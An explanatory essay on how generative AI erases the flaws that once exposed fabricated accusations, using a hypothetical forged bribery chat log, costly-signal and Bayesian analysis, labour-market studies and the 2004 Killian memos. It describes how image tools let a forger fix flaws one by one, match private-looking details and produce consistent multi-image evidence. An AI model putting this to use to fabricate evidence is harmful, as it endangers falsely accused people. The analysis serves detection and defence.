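# How AI removes the quality signals that once exposed fabricated accusations

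## What a fabricated accusation is and what gives one away

A fabricated accusation is a claim that someone did wrong, supported by evidence that the accuser or a helper invented or altered. The evidence may be a letter, a recording, a photograph, a set of messages or a published story. Forgers have often given themselves away through poor work, such as a misspelled name, a typeface that did not exist at the supposed date, or an audible cut in a tape. These faults are quality signals, features of how well an item is made that help a reader judge whether it is genuine. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written request, now lets people with no craft skill produce polished work in seconds. How much protection the falsely accused lose depends partly on which faults the software removes and partly on how well those faults protected people before. Honest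 accusers are also affected, because their evidence has to compete with the fakes.

In a hypothetical case, Halloran buys supplies for a hospital, and Pike, who sells bandages, has just lost the hospital's contract. Pike fabricates a chat with Halloran and sends a screenshot of it to the hospital's director. In the chat, Halloran appears to ask for 5,000 euros by bank transfer in return for renewing the contract, and Pike appears to answer that the money is on its way.

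Several other situations would look much the same to the director. Pike might have a real message in which Halloran mentions 5,000 euros, meaning a deposit, and sincerely read it as a demand for a bribe. That is an honest mistake. Or Pike might report, without evidence, that Halloran asked for the money in the car park, which is an unproved allegation that may be true or false. Or Halloran might really have sent the demand, and Pike might have kept only a blurred, cropped screenshot with no date. That is a true accusation backed by poor evidence, and it may well look less convincing than the forgery.

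In one borderline case, Halloran demands the bribe by telephone, and Pike, who has no recording, forges a chat log to prove it. This counts as a fabricated accusation even though the charge is true, because the definition depends on the evidence and not on Halloran's guilt. Exposing the log therefore removes one reason to believe the charge, but it does not clear Halloran.

### Five signs of forgery

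Five things could betray Pike's log. They differ a good deal in how they fare against current software.

| Sign | What it might be in Pike's log | What current generators do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface fault: a defect visible on inspection | A misspelled name, stilted phrasing, a smudge around an altered time | Avoid most of them, and repair on request those the forger notices |
| Technical trace: a mark left by the tool or material used | The wrong typeface for the app, an odd compression pattern, file data naming an editing program | Reduce some old traces, leave new ones, and sometimes add a deliberate mark |
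| Content error: a statement that conflicts with known facts | A wrong job title, or a message sent while Halloran was in surgery | Get public facts right through web search, but have no access to private ones |
| Gap in provenance, the documented history of an item | No phone to examine, no account of who took the screenshot and when | Nothing |
| Effort: what a convincing fake would have cost | Days of skilled editing, over one lost contract | Cut it to cents and seconds |

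The worth of any sign depends on its likelihood ratio: how much more often the sign appears in forgeries than in genuine items. If 30 of every 100 forged chat logs contained a misspelled name, and 10 of every 100 genuine ones did, the ratio would be 3, and a misspelling would be modest evidence of forgery. At a ratio of 1 the sign says nothing. (The figures are made up. Nobody has counted.)

In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the image generators that developers had documented by 1 October 2026 and examined what each capability means for pictures offered as proof. Much of their material comes from the developers' own product descriptions. They warn that these descriptions cover what a product can do, but not how reliably it does it or how often people misuse it.

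### Surface faults

Suppose Halloran writes in Dutch and Pike's Dutch is poor. A log that Pike wrote unaided would contain Pike's mistakes. Chatbots now write fluent text in any widely used language, so those mistakes no longer give a forger away. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters investigation that showed chatbots helping to write convincing phishing messages, which pretend to come from a trusted sender. The computer scientist Ferrara argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) that generators can also imitate the style of a particular institution, community or individual, and that a message which fits its setting gives the reader fewer reasons to be suspicious.

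The words then have to appear on a believable screen. Early image generators garbled lettering so badly that they were nearly useless for forging anything with writing on it, but that weakness has largely gone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in April, lists dense text among the improvements, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* describes the gains in non-Latin scripts. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google moved its image editor in November to a newer model with even cleaner text. Wu and colleagues observe that the abilities that help poster designers can also produce realistic counterfeits of notices, invoices, receipts and "interface screenshots". Pike's log is one such screenshot. They add that accuracy still varies with the script, type size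 and layout. A chat is probably among the easier things to render, because it has short lines in a plain typeface.

Two Chinese news outlets, ThePaper and Jiemian News, tested this in April 2026. Wu and colleagues report that the tests included fabricated notices, identity documents and chat screenshots, and that the reporters changed portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents simply by asking for the changes. These trials cannot establish how often the method works, but they do show that trying it takes no special skill.

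Editing by request matters more than the quality of any first draft. Correcting one wrong time in a finished image used to take more handwork, which could leave a new smudge. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) describes a model that is better at changing only what the user asks for, keeps earlier changes in place over a long conversation, and does not degrade the picture as edits accumulate. Wu and colleagues infer that a forger can go back and fix conspicuous flaws one at a time, though they note that success depends on how stable the picture stays between rounds and whether the service starts refusing requests. The surface faults that survive will therefore mostly be ones the forger failed to notice. Pike, for example, speaks poor Dutch and is a bad judge of whether the Dutch attributed to Halloran sounds like Halloran's.

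AI can fake sound as well as pictures. If Pike wanted a voice message to go with the log, a generator could supply a deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered recording of a real person saying something they never said. Ferrara counts voice acting among the skills that a forger no longer needs, and lists a matching voice among the proofs that used to be hard to fake and are now easy to fake. The clearest examples come from fraud. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which criminals used public footage and voice recordings to fake a group video meeting, and an employee who mistook the people on screen for senior colleagues transferred large sums. Wu and colleagues describe a later scheme against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram that combined cloned voices of executives with impersonated message threads. Neither case involved an accusation, but if a faked voice can help persuade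 an employee to transfer money, a faked recording of someone asking for a bribe could presumably be convincing too.

This loss matters only to a limited extent, because a surface fault doesn't protect Halloran unless the director looks for one. Wu and colleagues argue that even a visibly imperfect image can cause a serious error when the recipient defers to the sender. A director who already distrusts Halloran may not look very hard.

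### Technical traces

A forgery that looks right can still carry marks of how it was made. The evidence on these marks is more favourable to the accused, though most of it concerns identity documents rather than chats.

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested whether publicly available image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen, Flux and Google's Nano Banana, could produce images that pass as real documents. The models reproduced the general appearance but not the structure or forensic detail, and Vinogradov concluded that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries good enough to survive expert examination. That study appeared in January, and the developers have released several stronger models since. A July survey, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), reaches a similar but more guarded conclusion. Generators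 reduce the classic signs of splicing (joining parts of two images) and copy-move editing (covering one part of an image with a copy of another part), but they do not yet produce identity documents that are free of artefacts in every region. Identity cards are hard to imitate because they have fixed typography, regulated field positions, dense text and template-specific backgrounds.

A trace of fabrication helps only someone who can find it. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) describes a test set of 27,000 synthetic document images from 13 generation methods. Detection programs were substantially less accurate on AI-made documents than on AI-made photographs, even when the same generators had produced both. The documents did contain traces, but these were spread unevenly, and the more useful ones were in areas dense with text.

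A chat screenshot probably gives an examiner less to work with than an identity card. The app fixes the typeface and spacing, but users change the text size, background and phone, and no authority publishes a template. The picture may also have passed through two or three messaging services before reaching the director, and each may have compressed it again. Results from identity cards are therefore roughly the best Halloran can expect from technical traces.

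Generators also leave new kinds of traces on purpose. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company attaches content credentials (signed records, under the C2PA standard, of how a file was created and edited) and adds an invisible watermark. If Pike's screenshot carries either, the director has strong evidence that an AI tool had a part in it. The director learns very little if both are missing because, as Wu and colleagues explain, an unmarked picture may be a real capture, the product of a generator that adds no mark, or a marked file that lost its mark in ordinary handling. Some capable models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them outside the developer's supervision.

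### Content errors

A forger who invents a scene has to fill in its background, and used to do so from memory. Wrong titles, wrong dates and buildings in the wrong place have all exposed forgeries. Several image generators now look these details up. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 describes live web search as part of making the picture, along with reasoning that turns a basic request into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". Google's *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* describes a model that uses pictures from web search to make its depictions more detailed. According to Engadget, OpenAI's model can also check its own output.

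For Pike, this means the hospital's logo will be current. If the log comes with a photograph of a meeting, the café in it can have the right awning and the street outside the right sign. Wu and colleagues point out that accurate surroundings make a false event harder to spot in a casual check, because the details a reader can easily look up are all true. They advise treating the accuracy of the background and the truth of the event as separate questions.

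Web search reaches only what is on the web. A hospital's records would show whether Halloran was in surgery on the afternoon of the supposed message. Only a handful of people know whether the two had moved to another app by then, whether Halloran ever used Pike's first name, or whether the contract was even Halloran's to renew. A generator has no way to get these details right unless Pike supplies them. Errors that a stranger could catch with a search engine are therefore becoming rare, but a fabrication can still contain errors that only Halloran or a colleague could catch. How well that protects Halloran depends on who Pike is. An outsider will guess and sometimes guess wrong, while a former assistant with two years of real messages to consult would make few such errors, with or without AI.

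Catching the error also depends on somebody asking Halloran. A private error comes to light when the accused sees the evidence in detail and can answer it. If the director acts on the screenshot without showing it to Halloran, the error won't help expose the fabrication.

### Provenance, and what a generator cannot supply

Provenance is the documented history of who made an item, what they made it with, and who has handled it since. A screenshot on its own has hardly any, so the director's obvious next step is to ask for the things that would exist if the conversation had happened.

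The first is Pike's phone, which should still have the conversation in the app, where an examiner could look at it instead of at a picture of it. Halloran's phone should hold the same exchange, since messages leave copies with both parties, but Halloran could have deleted it, so its absence would not settle the matter. The log also refers to a transfer of 5,000 euros, which would leave entries at two banks. Finally, someone may have been in the room when Pike received the demand, or heard about it from Pike that day, and the director can question that person.

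A generator can produce a picture of any of these, such as a bank statement with the right logo and a plausible reference number, but it cannot put an entry in the bank's ledger. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that accounting staff compare a screenshot of a transfer with the transaction records, that lawyers compare an image of a contract with the signed original, and that nobody treat a seal or a number inside an image as proof that the image is authentic. A valid content credential can document how a file was made, but the event the file depicts may still never have happened.

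Witnesses need more care than the rest. Ferrara warns of manufactured "credible witnesses", online accounts that appear consistent over time and across platforms but have no real person behind them. If three former suppliers write in to say that Halloran asked them for money too, all three might be Pike. A witness is harder to fabricate if the director can meet them and confirm that they worked for a former supplier.

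AI does nothing to fill a gap in provenance. Full provenance is good evidence that an item is genuine, but a gap was never strong evidence of forgery, because genuine evidence often has one too. People change phones, delete conversations, and forward screenshots without expecting anyone to ask where they came from. A truthful accuser who has lost the phone is in the same position as Pike. A guilty manager can exploit this uncertainty by calling a real screenshot fake, a benefit that researchers call the liar's dividend.

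### Effort and price

The last sign, which lies outside the log, is how much effort the evidence seems to have taken. A reader who sees an elaborate piece of evidence may conclude that nobody would go to such trouble to fake it over a bandage contract. Ferrara makes the general point that many institutions built their procedures for a world in which certain proofs "were costly to fabricate and therefore informative". Making paperwork look real took skill, time and money that few people with a grudge had.

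The financial cost of faking a picture has nearly disappeared. When OpenAI first offered its image model to outside developers in 2025, a square picture cost roughly 7 cents at medium quality and 19 cents at high quality. *GPT Image 2.5*, a Grida pricing guide that quotes OpenAI's cost calculator, lists current prices of about 1.3 cents and 5.3 cents, excluding charges for the request itself and any reference pictures. A hundred high-quality drafts of Pike's log would therefore cost a little over five dollars. Google's comparable model costs about 7 cents a picture through its developer service and is free, within limits, in the Gemini app, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*.

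Faking a picture now takes little time as well. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) says a low-quality picture can take as little as six seconds, and puts total use at 4 billion images a week, up from the 3 billion the company reported in September. Nearly all of those pictures are presumably harmless, and Wu and colleagues caution that prices measure access, not abuse. But a low price makes trial and error affordable, so a forger can produce many versions and keep the best. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence by one small team, produced 1,200 evidence-style images by putting 200 descriptions through six off-the-shelf generators.

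Refusals restore some of the difficulty of fabricating evidence. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 acknowledges that the model's realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people and events, and describes filters that check the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. In an automated test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the two versions of the model let one through in 1.09% and 1.41% of attempts. Those rates are low for a deliberately hostile test, but they are of little use in judging Pike's case, because the published results cover categories such as sexual content, violence, hate, politics and general wrongdoing, with no separate figure for forged documents or chats. A filter can probably recognise gore more easily than it can detect that a conversation about a payment, shown on a phone screen, never happened. A company's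 filters also don't cover a model that somebody has downloaded.

A plain chat screenshot was never very hard to fake. The larger change is in the supporting material that might come with it. A forger with modest resources used to stop at one item, because each additional one took as much work again and added chances to make a mistake. AI has removed that restraint, so the director may now receive a whole file of fabricated evidence.

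### Several images from one source

Suppose the director hesitates, and Pike sends three photographs. One shows Halloran and Pike at a café table, another the same table from the far side with an envelope on it, and the third the two of them in the car park afterwards. The face and jacket are the same in all three.

Agreement of this kind used to be some evidence that images were real, because it was hard to place one man convincingly in three scenes, in the same clothes and under matching light. Image generators now offer this consistency as a standard feature, which advertisers and storyboard artists want. Wu and colleagues report that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five people consistent from picture to picture. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* describes a mode that makes up to eight matching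 images in one pass. Wu and colleagues therefore consider agreement among images that share a reference only weak corroboration.

Corroboration is support from a source independent of the item in question. Suppose the director thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that a photograph like the first would turn up even if no meeting had taken place. If three strangers had each taken one of the pictures independently, the chance of all three turning up without a meeting would be 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 125, and the director would have good reason to believe the meeting happened. But this multiplication assumes that whether one picture is fake has no bearing on whether the others are. If Pike made all three from one reference photograph, then once the first is fake the other two are almost certain to follow. The chance is then about 1/5 × 1 × 1, which is still 1 in 5, so the three pictures together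 are no stronger evidence of a meeting than one.

More realistic pictures would not help, and neither would more of them. The same goes for the rest of Pike's file. The chat log, the voice message and the photographs agree with each other because one person decided what they should show. Even real photographs have a milder form of this problem. If Pike had taken three genuine photographs of a real lunch, all three would show that the lunch took place and still leave open what was in the envelope.

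Further evidence helps test an accusation if it could have counted against the accuser. Pike's fourth photograph could not have done so, because Pike would not have sent an unfavourable one. The bank, however, made its record of Pike's account for its own purposes, before there was any dispute. If that record shows no transfer of 5,000 euros that month, the message in which Pike reports sending the money needs an explanation.

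## Why mistakes were informative and what theory predicts without them

Pike could always fake a chat log, unlike the bank's record, but making it look right took work that someone with a real conversation to show did not have to do. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, and their theory gives a fairly exact condition for when it works.

### Costly signals

The theory began with a hiring problem in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer cannot see how productive applicants are and has to judge them by what they present. Spence used the term "indices" for features applicants can't change, such as age, and "signals" for features they can acquire, such as education, though doing so takes money, time and mental strain.

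Spence's example has two groups of applicants, one whose members are each worth 1 to the employer and one whose members are each worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant ½. The employer sets a bar, y*, and pays 2 to applicants with at least that much education and 1 to the rest. A less productive applicant who reaches the bar keeps 2 − y*, which is less than the 1 they would get without education if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant keeps 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So if the bar is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get an education, and the employer can identify them without error.

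This depends entirely on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. But a general fall in costs need not matter. If both groups' costs fell to a tenth, the employer could raise the bar to between 10 and 20 units and sort applicants as well as before.

With accusations, the two groups are truthful accusers and forgers, and the signal is a document without faults. Someone who really received a demand from Halloran gets the right typeface, plausible times and natural Dutch just by taking a screenshot. Pike had to fabricate all three. AI has made that nearly as easy as taking the screenshot, while the honest accuser's task was already too simple to get any easier. The director can't restore the difference by setting a stricter standard, because a document can't be improved beyond having no mistakes.

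By the same condition, some kinds of polish were never good signals. How much effort it takes to spell well in a letter of complaint depends on the writer's schooling and first language, not on honesty. A truthful cleaner who learned Dutch as an adult has to work harder on a flawless letter than a well-educated liar does. A phone with the conversation still in the app is a much better signal, since an honest accuser only has to hand it over.

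In Spence's model, the employer finds out after hiring how productive a person is, and corrects any mistaken belief about what education indicates. This part of the model doesn't fit the director's situation well, because the director may never learn whether Pike's log was real. A habit of trusting tidy documents could therefore last long after it stopped being justified.

### How much an error should count

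Before looking at an item, the director estimates the odds that it is forged. Under Bayes' rule, the director then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of the item's contents.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 100 documented accusations rest on forgeries, and that visible errors appear in 60% of the forgeries and 10% of the genuine items. Then 12 forgeries and 8 genuine items contain an error, so an item with an error has a 60% chance of being a forgery. The other 80 items include 8 forgeries, so an item without an error has a 10% chance. The odds of forgery start at 1:4, and an error, with a likelihood ratio of 6, raises them to 6:4.

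Even before AI, visible mistakes were a useful but far from reliable sign of fabrication. Eight of 20 forgers made none, and eight truthful accusers came under suspicion because they made some.

| Situation | Forged and genuine items | Errors in forgeries | Errors in genuine items | Chance of forgery, given an error | Chance of forgery, given no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 and 80 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
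| AI cleans up forgeries | 20 and 80 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, with three times as many forgeries | 60 and 80 | 10% | 10% | 43% | 43% |
| Only forgers use AI, and use it well | 20 and 80 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 21% |
| Only truthful accusers use AI | 20 and 80 | 60% | 2% | 88% | 9% |

If AI cuts the error rate in forgeries to 10%, the same as in genuine items, the likelihood ratio falls to 1. Both figures become 20%, which is what the director would have guessed without opening the file. An error still looks suspicious, but it no longer helps the director tell a forgery from a genuine item.

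AI also makes forgery quicker, which changes the starting odds but not the likelihood ratio, because people who would not have spent a week on a forgery may spend five minutes on one. If forgeries triple while the number of genuine items stays the same, 60 of the 140 items are forged, and every item, clean or not, has a 43% chance of being forged. A director who kept using the old figures would put that chance at 10% for a clean item. This mistake is realistic, since readers in experiments have failed to discount AI-polished text.

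### What truthful accusers lose

The same calculation gives the credence that a truthful accuser deserves from a reader who knows the figures. Before AI, a truthful accuser with a clean document deserved 90% credence. Better forgeries reduce that to 80%, and more of them reduce it to 57%, even though the accuser has done nothing differently.

Truthful accusers whose evidence contains an error fare better, rising from 40% credit to the same 57% as everyone else. They deserved less before because their blurred or misspelled items looked like the forgeries. Across all 80 truthful accusers, average credit falls from 85% to 80% when forgeries improve, and then to 57% when they multiply. In this example, the increase in the number of forgeries harms honest people far more than the improvement in their quality, though the harm would be smaller if forgeries less than tripled, as assumed here.

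AI does not necessarily help forgers. Before AI, the average forgery received 60% credit because most contained a visible mistake. Better workmanship raises that to 80%, but the increase in the number of forgeries lowers it to 57%. Forgers are better off after AI mainly if readers are slow to adjust.

*Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) makes the same point about text in general. Readers often value a text as evidence of a hidden quality in the writer, such as knowledge or sincere interest. Even when the writer never used AI, "its availability alone can weaken the artifact's value as evidence". Ferrara calls the result an "epistemic tax", meaning the extra effort needed to establish what happened and who said what.

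### When AI helps one side more

So far forgers have caught up with honest accusers, but they could also come to make fewer mistakes. Suppose only forgers use AI, and their error rate falls to 2% while truthful accusers still make mistakes in 10% of their items. On average, 0.4 of the 20 forgeries would then contain an error, compared with 8 of the 80 genuine items. An item with an error would have about a 5% chance of being forged, compared with 20% for all items, so an error would be evidence that the item is genuine.

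This could not last long against attentive forgers. A forger who knows that readers trust typos can ask for them, and typos are no harder for a forger to produce than for anyone else. Once forgeries contain errors as often as genuine items do, the ratio returns to 1.

The opposite case, in which truthful accusers use AI to remove their mistakes and forgers cannot, is more encouraging. An error would then be a much stronger warning, with an 88% chance of forgery. This case is implausible for spelling mistakes but plausible for mistakes about private facts. An honest accuser can have a chatbot check every date in a complaint against real messages, but Pike has no true record of the bribe to check against.

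Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, worked out a general version of this for employers and investors. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort, the sender's expertise, the boost from AI, and chance. AI's effect on the reader's accuracy depends on how the boost is related to expertise. If AI helps novices and experts by similar amounts, or novices somewhat more, pitches become more alike and the reader makes more mistakes. If it helps experts far more, pitches differ more and the reader makes fewer. The reader also makes fewer mistakes if AI helps novices so much that their pitches become better than the experts', because a reader who knows this can treat a worse pitch as a sign of expertise, as with the typo.

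They then had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and compared evaluators' estimates of the writers' expertise with their actual expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9% on average. It also made evaluators about 6 to 9% more willing to seek costlier information, such as background investigations. But the estimates became more accurate for writers from non-English-speaking countries, because AI helped the experts among them significantly more than the non-experts.

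That exception probably applies to accusations better than the average effect does. Clumsy English presumably hid some of those writers' expertise, much as clumsy Dutch might hide the truthful cleaner's honesty. The average effect comes from writers who were trying to impress and had no need to invent evidence, so the experiments did not measure how much AI helps a forger compared with an honest accuser.

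### Errors left in on purpose

Some fraudsters may have a reason to leave their work crude. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examined e-mails that promise a share of a fortune to anyone who helps move it abroad. In one online catalogue of these e-mails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries, although the story had become a joke. The senders lied about everything else, so they could easily have claimed to be in another country, such as Switzerland.

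Herley argues that a more believable letter would mostly attract people who would back out before paying. Sending the letter costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a long correspondence, so it helps the scammer to put these people off at the start with an absurd letter. Herley attributes this filtering to the far-fetched story rather than to bad spelling, but crude mistakes could have the same effect.

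The argument depends on how many people will eventually pay. If following up a reply costs C, a successful fraud yields a net gain of G, and a fraction d of people will eventually pay, then pursuing everybody is profitable only when d is greater than C/(G + C). For example, if a follow-up costs 50 euros of labour and the gain is 2,000 euros, pursuing everybody is profitable only if more than 2.4% of people would fall for the fraud. If the real figure is 1 in 10,000, pursuing everybody loses money, so the fraudster needs a filter.

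The evidence for this is thin. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the e-mails scammers sent and had no data on which ones succeeded. It suggests that crude e-mails may come from fraudsters who can't do better, because newcomers copy a format that once worked for a friend or lack the contacts and money to set up a convincing story elsewhere.

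The argument for deliberate crudeness rarely applies to smears. Crudeness helps only if the accuser must put effort into each person who responds and benefits from reaching a credulous few. Pike has to convince one reader, and gains nothing if that reader laughs at the accusation. Someone who spreads a story about a politician usually wants as many people as possible to believe it. The argument might apply to someone who circulates a wild accusation to recruit donors or followers willing to harass the target.

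AI weakens the argument even there. Ferrara points out that chatbots can now build rapport, adapt their tone and lead a victim through a fraud in several steps. If that cuts the cost of each follow-up in the example from 50 euros to 10 cents, pursuing everybody becomes profitable once 1 person in 20,000 will fall for it. The fraudster then no longer needs the filter and has no reason not to send the better letter.

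### A market that lost a signal

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) comes closest to measuring the whole process, in the market for freelance programming. It uses internal data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications.

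The researchers used the website's records to measure effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job and the submission of the application. To measure the signal, they had a language model grade each proposal on nine criteria and combined the grades into a score from 0 to 18. Most of the weight went to tailoring, meaning whether the worker had clearly read the post, avoided boilerplate and understood the task. Proposals that a worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier application got no credit for tailoring.

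Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and employers valued the result. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as a price cut of $25.67, on jobs worth between $30 and $250. Good proposals also predicted good work, mostly because they reflected effort. Workers spent under a minute and a half on average, so a signal can evidently work even when it takes little effort, as long as it takes more than a weaker candidate thinks it is worth.

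In April 2023 the website introduced a button that wrote the proposal. AI-written proposals averaged 11.9 on the tailoring score, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that workers spent less time on scored higher, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Proposals' scores varied more than before, but tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would finish the job with a top rating. By the spring and summer of 2024 employers valued the same one-step improvement at $14.85.

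To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures assume the signal is lost completely, but real employers still attached some value to it, so its weakening probably had a smaller effect on actual hiring.

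Three differences limit how far this applies to accusations, and the most important is what employers valued. Even before ChatGPT, they valued the fit between the proposal and the particular job, while clear English, a professional tone and a list of relevant skills had no statistically significant value to them. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, reports a similar result. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations, because the improvement was concentrated in standardised passages that recruiters cared less about. By the same reasoning, detail that fits Halloran matters more in Pike's log than correct spelling. Such detail is harder for a forger to produce than for a freelancer, because a job post contains everything the software needs to tailor a proposal, while nobody has published how Halloran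 writes to suppliers.

The employers could also see whether the work got done, and their reliance on proposals began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared. People who judge accusations seldom find out so quickly whether they were right, if they find out at all. The freelancers may have exaggerated, but they were competing to do real jobs and had no incentive to harm a third person.

Two side effects may still carry over to accusations. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, though the study does not attribute the whole increase to AI. Employers also gave more weight to reputation scores on the website, which the AI tool could not produce. The value they placed on a one-standard-deviation better score rose from about $28 to $46. A director who can no longer judge the document may likewise rely on the reputation of the person who brought it, which would favour a well-regarded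 forger over an unknown cleaner telling the truth.

### Tone and the act of writing

Readers also judge a writer by how rough the text is. A letter full of insults suggests a grudge, whatever the quality of its evidence, and a writing assistant will usually remove the insults.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured how much polishing hides. They took messages that people had already rated for hostility, politeness, distress and other qualities, asked four small, freely downloadable language models to polish them, and used software to rate the results. The hostility score of one mildly dismissive comment fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after polishing, while that of an openly hostile comment fell from 0.93 to 0.01, making it score lower than the dismissive one.

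Across the tests, the hostility signal fell by 9.7 percentage points for each tenth of a message that a model rewrote, while the signals for irony, empathy and topic each fell by less than one point. When half the senders polished their messages with the model that edited most heavily, the software found 73% of the most hostile senders who had written unaided and 6% of those who had polished. The loss varied widely by model. The model that edited least changed a tenth of the words and preserved 94% of the hostility signal.

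Chen and Chen also asked whether a reader could learn to compensate. If polishing made every message sound calmer by the same amount, a reader who knew this could adjust. But when Chen and Chen retrained the software on text polished by the model that edited most heavily, it recovered only 39% of what it had lost, because messages of quite different hostility had become nearly identical. No amount of experience would help a reader tell those messages apart. In terms of the earlier example, the likelihood ratio itself had moved towards 1.

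The 6% does not measure the share of malicious accusers a director could still detect, because the readers were programs and the messages were everyday comments and requests. Hostility is also a poor sign of forgery, since people who have really been wronged are often furious. A truthful accuser might even benefit from an assistant that keeps a reader from dismissing the complaint as a vendetta. The finding on distress is more troubling. That same model made messages sound more distressed whatever their original level of distress, and it raised the calm ones most, so a victim's letter and a detached fabricator's letter could sound more alike.

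Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour add that writing does more than leave evidence. It can improve the writer's thinking, which is why courts ask judges to give reasons. It can also be part of what gives a text its standing, as when a guilty plea counts only if the defendant makes it through the proper procedure. They call the separation of a text from the human activity that used to produce it "decoupling".

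Both functions matter for accusations. If Pike has honestly mistaken a deposit for a bribe, writing out what happened, in order, gives Pike a chance to notice the gap. A chatbot that turns three angry lines into a four-page complaint removes that chance and makes the mistaken accusation look better considered than it was. A sworn statement has force because a particular person has accepted the consequences of lying, and that same person still swears to it when software drafts the words.

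Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour warn that a repair may restore one function and leave out the others. An interview would show the director how much Pike knows, but only after Pike has committed to the complaint. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so how often AI-drafted complaints contain this kind of mistake remains an open question.

### Institutions that vouch for accusations

Many people hear of an accusation only after a newspaper, regulator or personnel department has endorsed it, and they rely on that endorsement instead of examining the evidence. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, analyse this kind of reliance mathematically for scientific journals, and suggest that app stores and marketplaces with quality badges face the same problem. They do not extend the analysis to accusations.

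In their model, an institution's endorsement is worth more when a larger share of the work it endorses is genuine. Suppose a newspaper's checks let through 90% of genuine accusations and 20% of forged ones. With the 80 genuine and 20 forged accusations from the earlier example, it publishes 72 true stories and 4 false ones, so 95% of what it prints is genuine. If the number of forgeries triples, that share falls to 86%, even though the checks are as good as before. Coming forward exposes a truthful source to retaliation, and some will decide that a less trusted newspaper isn't worth the risk. If half of the truthful sources stay away, the share drops to 75%, which gives the rest less reason to come forward.

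Bichler and Gopal show that this process can end in collapse, with no genuine submissions at all. In their model, participation holds up until the amount of endorsed junk passes a threshold, then suddenly disappears. Nobody can tell from the model alone where that threshold would lie for a newspaper.

Their other main result concerns the credit reviewers give for good presentation. When good presentation took a lot of effort, a little credit for it did no harm. As it gets easier, the same credit diverts more effort from substance into polish, so a review process can become harmful even though the reviewers behave as before. Ignoring presentation therefore becomes more valuable. This result applies less neatly to accusations, because a scientist can do more research but a truthful accuser cannot add to the wrongdoing that took place. An accuser can still choose between tidying the file and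 looking for another witness, and an office that rewards tidy files encourages the wrong choice.

Ignoring presentation discards whatever information it still contains. In the example, a director who disregarded errors before AI would have treated every item as a 20% risk, when a glance could have separated the 60% risks from the 10% ones. Once forgeries contain errors no more often than genuine items do, the director loses no information by disregarding errors.

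## How forged accusations were exposed before AI, and when exposure failed

There are no real historical error rates to replace the invented ones in the hospital director's example, only individual cases, some very well documented. If bad workmanship protected the falsely accused, people should have stopped believing a badly made forgery soon after they looked at it closely, and in one famous case that is roughly what happened.

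### The memos about George W. Bush

On 8 September 2004, eight weeks before the US presidential election, the CBS News programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* broadcast a story about George W. Bush's military service. According to CBS News, the story alleged that Bush had received favourable treatment to get into the Texas Air National Guard and had then not fulfilled all its requirements. Part of the evidence was a set of memos dated 1972 and 1973, supposedly written by Bush's late commander, Jerry Killian.

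Bloggers challenged the memos within hours because an "i" took up less room than an "m", while most typewriters of the period gave every letter the same width. The Washington Post compared the memos with more than 100 records from the same Guard unit and found none with that kind of spacing. This evidence was suggestive but not conclusive because, as a former typewriter repairer pointed out, IBM had sold office machines that could vary the spacing.

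The font specialist Thomas Phinney had a stronger argument. The most advanced of those IBM machines had seven letter widths, while the common characters of Times New Roman, then Microsoft Word's default typeface, have about thirteen. Small differences in width add up along a line, so the IBM machines and Word end lines in different places, and the memos' line endings matched Word's. Phinney offered $1,000 to anyone who could reproduce them on office equipment from 1972, and nobody tried.

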